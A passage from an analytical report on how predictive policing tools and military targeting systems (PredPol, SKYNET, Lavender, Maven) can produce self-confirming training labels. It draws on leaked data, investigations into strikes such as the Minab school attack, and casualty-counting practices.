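### PredPol's leaked predictions

Trials cover a few months of supervised use. The Markup studied ordinary use by analysing PredPol predictions that the technology news site Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server. After exclusions, the data contained more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 American police and sheriff's departments between 2018 and 2021.

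The Markup added up the predictions for each census block group, an area with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, they had a higher proportion of low-income households. The relationship was weaker across all block groups, where the median correlation with the number of predictions, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents.

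These figures show unequal targeting but not a feedback loop. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that residents reported more crime in the places with more predictions. If so, the pattern could arise without patrols influencing it, although unequal reporting could still make the predictions inaccurate, as in the Bogotá simulation. The Markup also found more arrests per resident in the most-targeted areas. Patrols that followed the predictions could have caused this, but so could a difference that existed before the departments bought the software.

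The records also leave it unclear whether officers acted on the forecasts, and a forecast that officers ignore cannot affect what they record. The Markup made more than 100 requests for public records, but only two departments supplied any data on officers' responses. The data from Portage, Michigan, covered just two days. Those from Plainfield, New Jersey, which may be incomplete, showed officers responding to less than 2 per cent of predictions. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations and more than an hour at some.

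In the eleven departments that gave The Markup arrest data, arrest rates in predicted areas were about the same on days with and without a prediction. This is some evidence against a large immediate effect on arrests, but The Markup could not separate arrests made on patrol from those that followed a call. It also totalled the predictions over the whole period, which shows where they fell but not whether they became more concentrated. A test for a feedback loop would need to follow the predictions month by month and match them with patrol logs and the source of each crime record.

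Some departments used the kinds of data most likely to create a loop. In Piscataway, New Jersey, PredPol made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences and labelled many others "DUI/DWI/Traffic", which covers drink-driving and other traffic offences. MacDonald said the company tells its customers to leave out offences that depend on officers' discretion, but each department decides how to use the software. Many of Piscataway's predictions fell on main roads and near businesses, in areas where The Markup counted mostly white residents, so any feedback there would not necessarily have pushed patrols towards Black neighbourhoods.

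Police in Kent, England, added nuisance offences to PredPol in 2013. The writer Cathy O'Neil, in a passage that Isaac quotes, says PredPol predicted these crimes best. Feedback could explain this accuracy, but so could people drinking in the same place every night.

### Arrest records from Los Angeles

Isaac re-examined the Los Angeles trial and reached a different conclusion from Brantingham and colleagues. He converted the arrests inside the boxes into rates per 100,000 residents of each racial group, and found that the rate rose significantly on algorithm days for Black people but not for Latino or white people. In Southwest, for example, the Black arrest rate rose by 122 per cent.

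That increase is the same as in the original counts, which rose from 71 to 158. The population of each group was the same on both kinds of day, so dividing by it cannot change the percentage. But it can change the result of a significance test, and Isaac appears to have applied the test to the rates, although it requires counts. Doing so makes a rise from two arrests to nine in Foothill, where Black people made up 3.4 per cent of the population, look like a difference between two large numbers. The original result was inconclusive, and Isaac's analysis does not establish that the algorithm increased racial disparity.

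Isaac also used city records to compare arrest rates before and after PredPol's introduction. He sorted neighbourhoods into four groups by their earlier level of recorded crime. In the group with the most recorded crime, the monthly Black arrest rate rose by about 48 per cent in Foothill, 38 per cent in Southwest and 56 per cent in North Hollywood. A feedback loop could explain these increases, but so could a citywide change in policing. The white arrest rate in the same group also rose, by 48 per cent in Foothill and 37 per cent in North Hollywood, and the comparison included no divisions without PredPol.

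Isaac found that more than 41 per cent of arrests in Foothill during the trial were for "quality of life" offences such as loitering and drug possession, while fewer than 11 per cent were for property crimes. Many arrests were therefore unrelated to the burglaries and car thefts that PredPol was forecasting. They would feed back into its forecasts only if the department later used them as training data.

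Isaac also looked for signs that police had manipulated their property-crime figures. He checked whether the digits 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the counts for small reporting districts, and found too many low digits in some months. But small districts naturally record many ones, twos and threes, so this is weak evidence of manipulation. Introducing PredPol had no statistically significant immediate effect on how evenly the digits were spread in any of the three divisions. In North Hollywood, the digits drifted further from an even spread in the months after the trial. Isaac describes this trend as significant at the 5 per cent level in his text, but marks it as significant only at the 10 per cent level in his table.

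Officers' accounts suggest how forecasts might affect records. Isaac reports that Sean Malinowski, a deputy chief in Los Angeles, found that officers felt "hyper-alert" inside the boxes, which supports the concern that they scrutinize those areas more closely. In Burbank, California, officers complained that PredPol sometimes sent them to places near a police station after a surge in reports there. If police record where someone reported a crime instead of where it happened, the model learns the wrong location even without a feedback loop.

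### Lists of people in Chicago and Florida

Chicago police introduced the Strategic Subject List in 2013 to score people on their risk of involvement in gun violence. The Markup cites a Chicago Sun-Times report that 85 per cent of those with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no record of violent crime. This is evidence of unequal targeting, but it does not show whether using the list had changed anyone's score.

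Homicides in the city fell, but the decline had begun before the list existed, and an evaluation by Saunders and colleagues, which Isaac summarises, found no additional reduction afterwards. The researchers also found that officers rarely used the list to protect people from violence and often used it to look for suspects in unsolved shootings.

That use could create self-confirming labels, because closer scrutiny of listed people makes them more likely to be arrested, and an arrest could raise their scores if the model used arrests. The evaluation, as Isaac describes it, supports the link between scrutiny and arrest but does not trace whether arrests affected later scores.

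Sheriff's deputies in Pasco County, Florida, checked on people on a list of predicted offenders more than 12,500 times, according to a Tampa Bay Times investigation cited by The Markup. At least one in ten people on the list were minors, and many of those had only one or two previous arrests. The published figures do not show how many new records these visits produced or whether those records affected later predictions.

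### Legal status

The European Union restricts predictions about people more tightly than predictions about places. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and under the European Commission's guidelines it generally does not cover forecasts about places. The British government announced in August 2025 that it would fund an AI-supported map of where crime is likely to occur in England and Wales, with prototypes due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030. In the United States, some cities have passed their own bans. Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, did so in 2020. Many other departments stopped using PredPol; of the 13 that replied to The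 Markup in 2021, 11 had done so. But according to the National Academies' account of the 2024 workshop, the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson observed that police now commonly use predictive analytics within their everyday systems. A department that ended its PredPol contract may therefore still be forecasting crime.

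## Where targeting systems get their training labels

Armed forces publish nothing about targeting comparable to police records, which at least show how many arrests followed a forecast. Outsiders have learned about the labels from leaked slides, anonymous testimony, officials' remarks and, since early 2026, press investigations into an American missile strike on a school in Iran. These sources deal mainly with three systems: SKYNET, an American programme that searched phone records for al-Qaeda couriers; Lavender, which Israel reportedly used to identify militants in Gaza; and Maven, the US military's main targeting software.

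### SKYNET and its seven known couriers

*SKYNET* (2015), a leaked internal presentation from June 2012 by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes an attempt to find couriers from the way they used their phones. NSA analysts took about 55 million phone identities seen in Pakistan and summarised each one's calls and travel in 80 features, such as the number of different cell towers it had connected to.

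The developers of one targeting model knew of seven phones that belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. For comparison, they drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. They trained the model on six of the couriers' phones and the random ones, checked how highly it ranked the seventh, and repeated this until each of the seven had been left out once.

To get more examples, they searched the agency's earlier intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the mobile numbers they found, keeping only those with "interesting" travel patterns. The table shows their results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by each courier's position in the ranking, so higher is better.

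| Examples of couriers used in training | False alarms when the model finds half the couriers | Mean reciprocal rank | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance | The same, in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

A model with a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent would wrongly flag about 4,400 of 55 million phones. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers and the model found half of those, about one flagged phone in ninety would belong to a courier.

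The rates are also uncertain. In *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), the data scientist Patrick Ball, whose group published the Oakland simulation, objects that the agency had very few known terrorists with which to train and test a model. If it used the same records for both, he says, its assessment is "ridiculously optimistic". The analysts did hold back each courier's phone before testing on it, which answers part of the objection. But they found four of the seven phones, which is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent. According to the article, the seven also came from a known group, while the comparison phones were random. Members of one group may share habits unrelated to carrying messages, and a model could learn those instead.

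Some of the assumed negatives may have been couriers' phones. The figures for a random order imply that about 0.13 per cent of all the phones were already under surveillance, or roughly 130 in a random draw of 100,000, though many of their owners were presumably not couriers. At the lowest false alarm rate, the model flagged only about eight of the 100,000, so a few wrong labels among those eight would change the rate considerably.

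The use of numbers from old reports is the clearest documented case of an agency turning its past work into training labels. The analysts chose the numbers partly for their travel patterns, which the model also used as inputs, so the new labels were bound to strengthen the link between unusual travel and suspicion. With these labels, the top of the list agreed better with the agency's existing surveillance. The mean reciprocal rank of the known couriers got worse, though with only seven test cases, that decline could be chance.

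The analysts took the 21 phones in the top 500 that were already under surveillance as a sign that they were "on the right track". This is a risky measure of success. If the agency had responded by placing 50 more phones from the list under surveillance, the same list would have scored 71, even if all 50 owners were harmless.

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist whom the slides list as a member of al-Qaeda. He has denied this "absolutely", according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who meets militants may well travel like a courier, so if the listing was wrong, the high score would still have seemed to confirm it.

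The slides do not document retraining on SKYNET's own results, but it was possible. If an analyst had written up one of its hits as a suspected courier, the report would have been the kind that the keyword search collected. The slides also do not connect the programme to any strike, despite the article's title. Deeks describes the NSA's algorithm as a way to find people who might have useful intelligence.

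### Lavender and the definition of an operative

The evidence on Lavender is testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously to Abraham (2024) for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. By their account, it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

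One source who had worked with the data scientists who trained the system told Abraham that they used "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A civil defence worker's phone may show calls to officials, trips to bombed buildings and contact with many strangers. A model trained on such a phone's data will give higher scores to other people with similar patterns. This is inherited bias, because the error began with a human decision about whom to include.

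The army reportedly approved wide use of the system after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets and judged 90 per cent of them correct. A 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed. Such a check can also miss errors caused by a loose definition of "operative". If the reviewers counted ministry employees as operatives, as the training data did, they would have judged those targets correct.

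After that, officers did not have to examine why the machine had flagged a target. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Such approval adds very little information to the machine's score. If the army recorded approved names as confirmed operatives and trained a later version of the model on them, it would be training the model largely on the model's own output, the case that Taori and Hashimoto study. Abraham does not report that the army did this. Sources also told him that the army often did not check whether a strike on a low-ranking target had killed the intended person, so strike results are unlikely to have supplied good labels.

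The army disputes the description and denies using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes it as saying that such information systems are "merely tools for analysts". No public document settles what the software does.

A loop could arise without retraining. Abraham cites a book in which the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, recommends features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Suppose a man gets a high score and joins the list of known militants. Everyone in his WhatsApp groups now shares a group with a known militant, so their scores may rise even though they have done nothing new. This would be a feature loop in Pagan and colleagues' terms, because the decision changes the recorded inputs. Bombing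 could also raise scores by forcing people to move and replace lost phones. Both mechanisms are inferences from the reported design, and none of the officers described them.

### Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, a team to build algorithms that would search drone video for objects and activity of interest. Deeks quotes its first assignment as "object detection, classification, and alerts". Models of this kind learn from images in which people have marked objects such as vehicles and buildings.

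*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, published by the Arms Control Association, relays an account by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, of how the current Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, was used in the 2026 war. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications in one picture of the battlefield. It also matched targets with the units best placed to strike them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot.

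Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven does. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference matters for labels because a point of interest that an officer develops into a target has passed through one more human judgement.

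These public statements and press reports describe what Maven does but contain almost nothing about the data it learns from. It is therefore possible, but not established, that Maven is retrained on the results of past strikes. Even the military might find this hard to investigate. According to Tech Policy Press, when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Without knowing whether AI was involved in a strike, nobody can separate records that a model helped to create from those that arose independently.

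### Recognising objects and judging people

If a model labels a shape in a drone image as a rocket launcher, an analyst can look at the same image and disagree. If two analysts each misread 10 per cent of images and their mistakes are independent, both will misread the same image only 1 per cent of the time, so a second opinion catches most errors. A later image from another angle, or a visit after the fighting, may show whether the label was right.

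Analysts infer that a man is a "combatant" from his contacts, movements and messages, because an image can't show that he belongs to an armed group. A second analyst who reopens the file will find the same evidence with the same flaws. If the label is based on a mistranslated message, both analysts will read the mistranslation. They will therefore tend to make the same errors, and the second review will correct few of them.

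Classifying people by behaviour is more prone to self-confirming labels than recognising objects, because the system's earlier output can enter a person's file as evidence, and there is often no separate observation to check it against. Object recognition can also have this problem, since drones film places that someone has already chosen to watch, and those places will supply most of the training images. But reviewers can correct a wrong label on a truck by checking the image.

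Deeks notes that in a conflict between states, enemy forces are easy to identify and their roles are generally predictable. Against al-Qaeda or Islamic State, the military has to work out people's affiliations and intentions. A behavioural model is most useful in this second kind of conflict, but the military also has the fewest reliable labels to train it on.

Some labels depend only partly on what an image shows. An image can show a building, a wall and a gate, but whether the building is a barracks or a school depends on its use.

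### Surveillance in the place of patrol

The parts of the policing loop have rough counterparts in targeting:

| Policing | Targeting | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Surveillance tasking, an order to watch a phone, person or place | The watching is usually secret |
| Discovered incident | A contact, trip or message that an analyst adds to an intelligence file | The act itself is often innocent |
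| Reported incident | A tip from an informant or an allied service | There are fewer tips, from fewer people |
| Arrest and trial | Detention or a strike | No court examines the evidence before a strike |
| Retraining on crime records | Retraining on files, target lists or damage assessments | No public source documents it |

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case that Airwars and AI Now Institute based on technologies in military use, shows how one act of surveillance leads to another. An algorithm detects unmarked trucks at a disused community centre, and the military then tracks every phone that enters the site. The system intercepts and translates a text from one of those phones, and the words "launching soon" trigger an emergency procedure. The system gives the phone's owner a score of seven out of ten, based partly on his social media contacts and three journeys near a base.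 That score is enough to classify him as a member of the opposing army, and the analyst has three minutes to review it.

Nobody would have read the text message if the algorithm had not flagged the building. Many other people in the town may have sent equally ambiguous messages that day, but nobody recorded them in a file.

Suppose two shopkeepers each phone a man on a watchlist once a month. The military records the first shopkeeper's calls every day and the second's on one day in seven. After six months, the first file has six suspicious calls and the second, on average, has fewer than one. A model that counts such calls will rate the first shopkeeper as more dangerous, which gives the military a reason to keep recording him. Dividing each count by the number of days of surveillance would correct the comparison, but only if someone had recorded that number.

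SKYNET is a partial exception. It drew on the records of all 55 million phones, so the amount of data on a person did not depend on earlier suspicion in the same way. The courier labels still did, because analysts took them from the phones of people the agency had already investigated.

Calls from the public limit the feedback loop in policing, but few people in a war zone will call a hostile army to report a crime, and hardly anyone will call to say that a neighbour is harmless. Armies do have informants, but these are likely to be concentrated where the army already has contacts, and some may name a rival or a creditor.

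### Where the comparison with policing fails

Crime has a legal definition, and courts test accusations against it. A conviction requires significant evidence, and even an arrest requires probable cause. In a later guest post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Deeks warns of a "portability trap", the harm that can follow when people move an algorithm from one social setting to another. American risk scores use facts such as age, employment and past convictions, in a society that the designers know fairly well. A military would have to train its model on people it had classed as threats and non-threats, and Deeks expects that those labels would be tested less rigorously than arrests and convictions. Findings about policing may therefore understate the errors in military labels.

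Predictive policing and military targeting also differ in deterrence. In Jabri's data, patrols reduced the serious crimes that would otherwise have brought them back to the same place. A man who does not know his calls are monitored has no reason to change them, so secret surveillance adds to his file without an offsetting deterrent effect. Armed groups that suspect surveillance do change their habits, but the civilians they live among may not.

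A person whom the military kills produces no further data, so any loop would have to pass through other people. His profile would stay in the training data as an example of a militant and raise the scores of people who resemble him. Scoring people by resemblance also raises a legal problem. Deeks notes that international humanitarian law allows a state to detain someone for security reasons only on the basis of that person's own activities, but a predictive algorithm judges him by what others with similar characteristics have done. She does not think this rules such algorithms out, because officials would still make the decision and judges also draw on their experience of earlier cases.

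Detention records come closest to providing a check. Deeks cites figures showing that American forces held at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq, and some of those records would allow a comparison between the initial suspicion and what interrogators later learned. But they cover only people whom someone chose to detain, so they too are selective labels. Officers also told Deeks that the military's data are scattered across many systems, so it may struggle to assemble the records.

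### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who put the dead at 168 or more, over 100 of them under 12.

The building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, so the original entry in the American target records may have been correct. According to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone cites, a wall separated the school from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls'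 school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that the school also had its own website.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but, according to The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times investigation, recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked why it stayed on the list for years.

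The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) described it as unable to meet current needs, and its replacement is years behind schedule. The Intercept (2026) quotes Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, as saying that reliance on outdated imagery was common.

Anonymous officials told CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and two of them said the motive was "expediency" (Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The Pentagon has not confirmed this.

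Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation, and several news organisations reached it through separate sources, but it is not an official finding. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the results of its investigation. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections.

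AI's role in the strike is less clear. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials who said the compound had probably been on a target list that people had built over decades. They thought software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake. Neither account rules out that Maven retrieved the old entry or helped move it through the system faster than reviewers could check it. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

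On this evidence, the Minab label was out of date. It began with an observation that may have been accurate, but the entry was not updated when the building changed. No source reports that a model's prediction produced the label or that any model later trained on it.

Repeated revalidation comes close to self-confirmation. Suppose a reviewer who compares new images with old ones would catch half of all sites that have changed use. Five approvals in a row from such reviewers would reduce the odds that a site had changed by a factor of 32. If the reviewers consult only the existing file, they will approve a school as readily as a barracks, and five approvals leave the odds unchanged. An officer who sees "revalidated" five times cannot tell which kind of review took place, and a model that used the number of reviews as a sign of reliability would count both kinds equally.

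The stale record could create a training loop if the military trained a model on strikes recorded as successful. According to Cohen, analysts completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week. Those stages covered basic questions, such as whether the missile had hit and damaged its intended target. A strike on a school that the database lists as a naval base can still pass that test, so the school could enter the training data as a correctly identified base. That is unlikely in this case because the deaths drew worldwide attention. The third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources called that delay unprecedented for such a prominent strike, while a US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

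## How people are classified after a strike

A battle damage assessment can confirm that a missile hit the right building without establishing who was inside. If a military trained a model on its strike records, the most important label would be the status of the people inside. The most detailed evidence on how armed forces assign that status comes from American operations since 2008, because leaks, lawsuits and reporters' visits to strike sites have exposed part of the record.

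### Battle damage assessment from the air

Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) write in *Rethinking the Drone War* that a damage assessment should cover harm to civilians as well as to the target. They expect that analysts judge this mostly from aerial surveillance in drone campaigns, where the United States has few troops on the ground. The assessment then depends on the same kind of camera that helped select the target and tends to miss the same things.

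*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes a June 2016 strike on a fighter riding a motorcycle near Mosul University. The strike killed five civilians and wounded four. One of the dead had been standing at a fruit stall under a tarpaulin, and another under the awning of an ice cream shop. The military reported only two injured civilians, both of whom had appeared in the pre-strike footage. Longer surveillance does not always reveal everyone present. War on the Rocks, a security policy site, recounts that persistent surveillance before a January 2015 drone strike failed to detect the American and Italian hostages whom the strike killed.

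Assumptions from the nomination also carry over. Lewis and Vavrichek explain that when forces mistake civilians for combatants, they report the dead as combatants and learn the truth later, if at all. In July 2008, in the Deh Bala district of Afghanistan, American aircraft attacked a group of people walking to a wedding. A military spokesman denied that any civilians had died. An American inquiry confirmed dozens of civilian casualties only after local people had found and identified the bodies.

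In July 2016, American special forces bombed the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, confident that they would kill 85 Islamic State (ISIS) fighters, and afterwards reported 85 fighters killed. A military investigation later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters. Reporters from The New York Times visited the hamlet, collected names and concluded that more than 120 civilians had died in four houses. Survivors told them there had been no sign of ISIS near those houses. If the survivors were right, the military had simply recorded its forecast of 85 dead fighters as the result. People made that forecast, and Khan does not mention any model being involved.

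Reviewing imagery can correct a label even if nobody visits the site. Analysts who replayed grainy footage from Ramadi on a 62-inch television realised that the "unknown heavy object" a man had dragged into a building was a child. In another case, reviewers compared six months of images of a supposed ISIS explosives factory and decided that it was more likely a cotton gin. But investigators never reviewed the video for most of the allegations of civilian deaths in the records that Khan obtained.

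Some false records are discovered by chance. In April 2016, the military reported that it had killed Neil Prakash, a well-known ISIS recruiter, in Mosul. The strike had killed four civilians, and months later Turkish border authorities had Prakash in custody. When the military kills an unknown man and wrongly records him as a fighter, the error cannot be discovered this way, because he will not be found alive later.

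### Counting the unidentified dead as enemies

Leaked documents on Operation Haymaker, an American campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, show how people killed in a strike can be given a default label when their identity is unknown. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reports that 27 airstrikes killed 155 people over five months in 2012, and that the military labelled all of them "enemy killed in action". Only 19 people were "jackpots", the military's term for intended targets.

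The anonymous intelligence source who supplied the documents said that analysts labeled a dead person an enemy unless evidence showed that the person was not a military-age male or was not a fighter. One strike summary recorded one enemy killed while confirmation that he was the intended target, a Taliban commander, was still pending.

The success rate of the 27 airstrikes depends on what is counted. The documents report 70 per cent (19 jackpots in 27 missions). Measured per person killed, about 12 per cent were intended targets. Counting everyone labelled an enemy as a success gives 100 per cent. The other 136 or so people killed may well have included fighters, such as a commander's companions, but the label does not distinguish fighters from civilians. In the same months, 27 ground raids killed two people and captured 61. Captives can be questioned, so a mistake about who they are may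 be discovered.

The American special operations command in Afghanistan declined to comment on the documents because the campaign remained classified. The documents cover only one campaign, and the explanation of the labelling rule comes from one person's testimony.

Lewis and Vavrichek quote a 2012 New York Times report that described a similar rule for the wider drone campaign. According to the report, the United States counted "all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. They do not confirm the report, but write that such a rule would conflict with international law and with American military practice in Afghanistan. The rule could also explain why officials gave very low figures for civilian deaths. In June 2011, John Brennan, then a White House adviser, said that drone strikes had not caused "a single collateral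 death" in about ten months. He could have said this sincerely if he counted every unidentified man as a combatant.

By contrast, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions provides that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States has not accepted that this rule binds every state. In its 2015 law-of-war manual, the Pentagon argued that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might require more certainty than "the realities of war" allow, according to The Intercept (2015). That dispute is about whom soldiers may attack, but Lewis and Vavrichek think a military should apply the same presumption when it counts the dead.

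The choice of default can change the statistics a great deal. The New America Foundation, a think tank, used press reports to count deaths from 370 American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2013, and listed at least 198 of the dead as "unknown". Lewis and Vavrichek calculated the results with and without those people:

| | Unknown people left out | Unknown people counted as civilians |
|---|---|---|
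| Civilians killed | 258 | 456 |
| Strikes that killed civilians | 32 (9%) | 75 (20%) |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The second column agrees better with other estimates. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 416 civilian deaths, and Pakistan's government told the United Nations that it had confirmed at least 400 and considered another 200 probable. The two press-based counts rely partly on the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but the government's figures come from a separate source. Limited access to Pakistan's tribal areas may have made all three counts too low.

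In Gaza, the problem may be that nobody checked who had been killed. If the officers' disputed account of Lavender is right, a record that a strike on a low-ranking target killed a militant would only repeat the nomination that led to the strike.

### What the default does to a model's record

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose strikes kill 100 people nominated by a target-identification system, of whom 60 are combatants and 40 are not. The military counts every unverified death as a combatant's and corrects only 4 of the 40 errors. It therefore records 96 combatants, and the system's recorded precision, the share of nominated people who were combatants, is 96 per cent instead of 60.

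If the military retrains the model on those records, it adds 36 people who were not combatants as confirmed examples of combatants. These false positives make up more than a third of the new combatant examples. This last step is hypothetical, since no public source documents such retraining.

The recorded figure also barely changes when the model gets worse. Suppose that with a later version, only 40 of the 100 people are combatants. If the military still corrects one error in ten, it records 94 combatants. True precision has fallen by 20 percentage points but recorded precision by only two, so a commander who watched only the recorded figure would hardly notice the decline.

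Counting every unidentified person as a civilian would protect people better as a rule for attack, but it would not produce accurate training labels either. Suppose investigators can positively identify 20 of the 60 combatants and 4 of the 40 civilians. If the military counts everyone else as a civilian, recorded precision is 20 per cent, and 40 combatants are wrongly labelled as civilians. If it keeps the 76 unidentified people in a separate category, it can conclude only that precision lies between 20 and 96 per cent, a wide range that includes the true figure of 60 per cent.

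### Ground surveys in Iraq and Syria

The example assumes that the military corrects one error in ten. Few data exist on the real rate, because measuring it requires someone to discover the errors independently.

For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, soon after ISIS had lost control of them. They interviewed witnesses and local officials, photographed bomb fragments and studied satellite images. For a systematic sample, they selected three areas that ISIS had held and gave the American-led coalition the coordinates and date ranges of all 103 airstrikes they had identified there.

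One in five of those strikes had killed civilians. Democracy Now! (2017) reported that the rate for Iraq in the coalition's own data was 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157. Khan told Airwars, a non-profit organisation that monitors civilian harm, that the 103 strikes had killed 75 civilians and that the coalition had admitted none of those deaths, which made the correction rate in this sample zero at the time.

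At the coalition's rate, fewer than one of the 103 strikes would have killed civilians, and Khan and Gopal found about 20 that did. Chance cannot explain this gap, but the choice of areas might explain part of it. Khan and Gopal did not pick the three areas at random from across Iraq, and at least one was a town centre, where a bomb is more likely to hit civilians than at an isolated position. The survey is therefore good evidence about those areas, and about the coalition's failure to record deaths there, but it does not give a reliable rate for the whole country.

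A mistake in choosing a target can carry over into the casualty record. In September 2015, the coalition published a video of a strike on what it called a car-bomb factory in Mosul. The buildings were the homes of Basim Razzo, an account manager at a telecommunications company, and his brother. The strike killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition did not count any of the four as civilians until Khan and Gopal raised the case.

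A spokesman for US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, told Khan and Gopal that the coalition was conducting "one of the most precise air campaigns in military history". The coalition also dismissed higher estimates from organisations such as Airwars because they relied on local news and testimony gathered from afar. That concern is reasonable for remote counts but does not apply to a survey based on visits to the sites.

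Khan's later investigation started from the military's own assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Through requests and lawsuits, The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 such assessments covering September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the allegations credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Its investigators visited the site in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. The unit that carried out a strike often investigated it.

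The Times visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, reporters could find the exact point of impact and people who had been there. Their findings differed from the files:

| | Military records | Sites that The Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents involving misidentified civilians | 4% | 17% |
| Incidents in which forces failed to detect civilians | about 20% | 37% |
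| Incidents with children among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |

Misidentification accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries at those sites. This error matters most for training data because a misidentified civilian enters the records as a combatant, whereas a civilian whom forces failed to notice may never enter them. It is also the error the military is least likely to find, since someone must first recognise that the dead person was a civilian. Lewis and a colleague made this point in a footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicting "systematic undercounting of misidentifications" where few troops were on the ground.

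The percentages cover only the sites that reporters could reach, so they do not represent the whole air war. The samples are also small. If the 17 per cent refers to the 35 sites with a known point of impact, it is based on about six incidents, and sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from 8 to 33 per cent. The low end of that range is still twice the military's figure.

In about 37 per cent of the credible cases, the allegation came from journalists or other organisations that had already investigated on the ground, and the military's death toll roughly matched theirs. In the rest, The Times found nearly twice as many civilian deaths as the military had acknowledged. The accuracy of the label thus depended on whether outsiders had already investigated at the site.

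Captain Bill Urban, a Central Command spokesman, replied that investigators might be unable to visit sites in hostile territory and that the military investigated every credible report. He acknowledged that "confirmation bias is a real concern" and that the military's figures did not always match those of outside groups.

CNA, the research organisation that published Lewis and Vavrichek's original studies, had access to military data from Afghanistan, where troops could inspect sites more often. Lewis and Vavrichek report that misidentification caused most of the civilian casualty incidents in earlier analyses of that war, compared with 4 per cent in the records from Iraq and Syria. The wars differed in many ways, so the contrast does not measure how many errors are missing from the Iraq and Syria records. But it is consistent with the view that cameras rarely reveal misidentification, and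 Lewis and Vavrichek add that assessments by ground forces were far less likely to overlook civilian harm.

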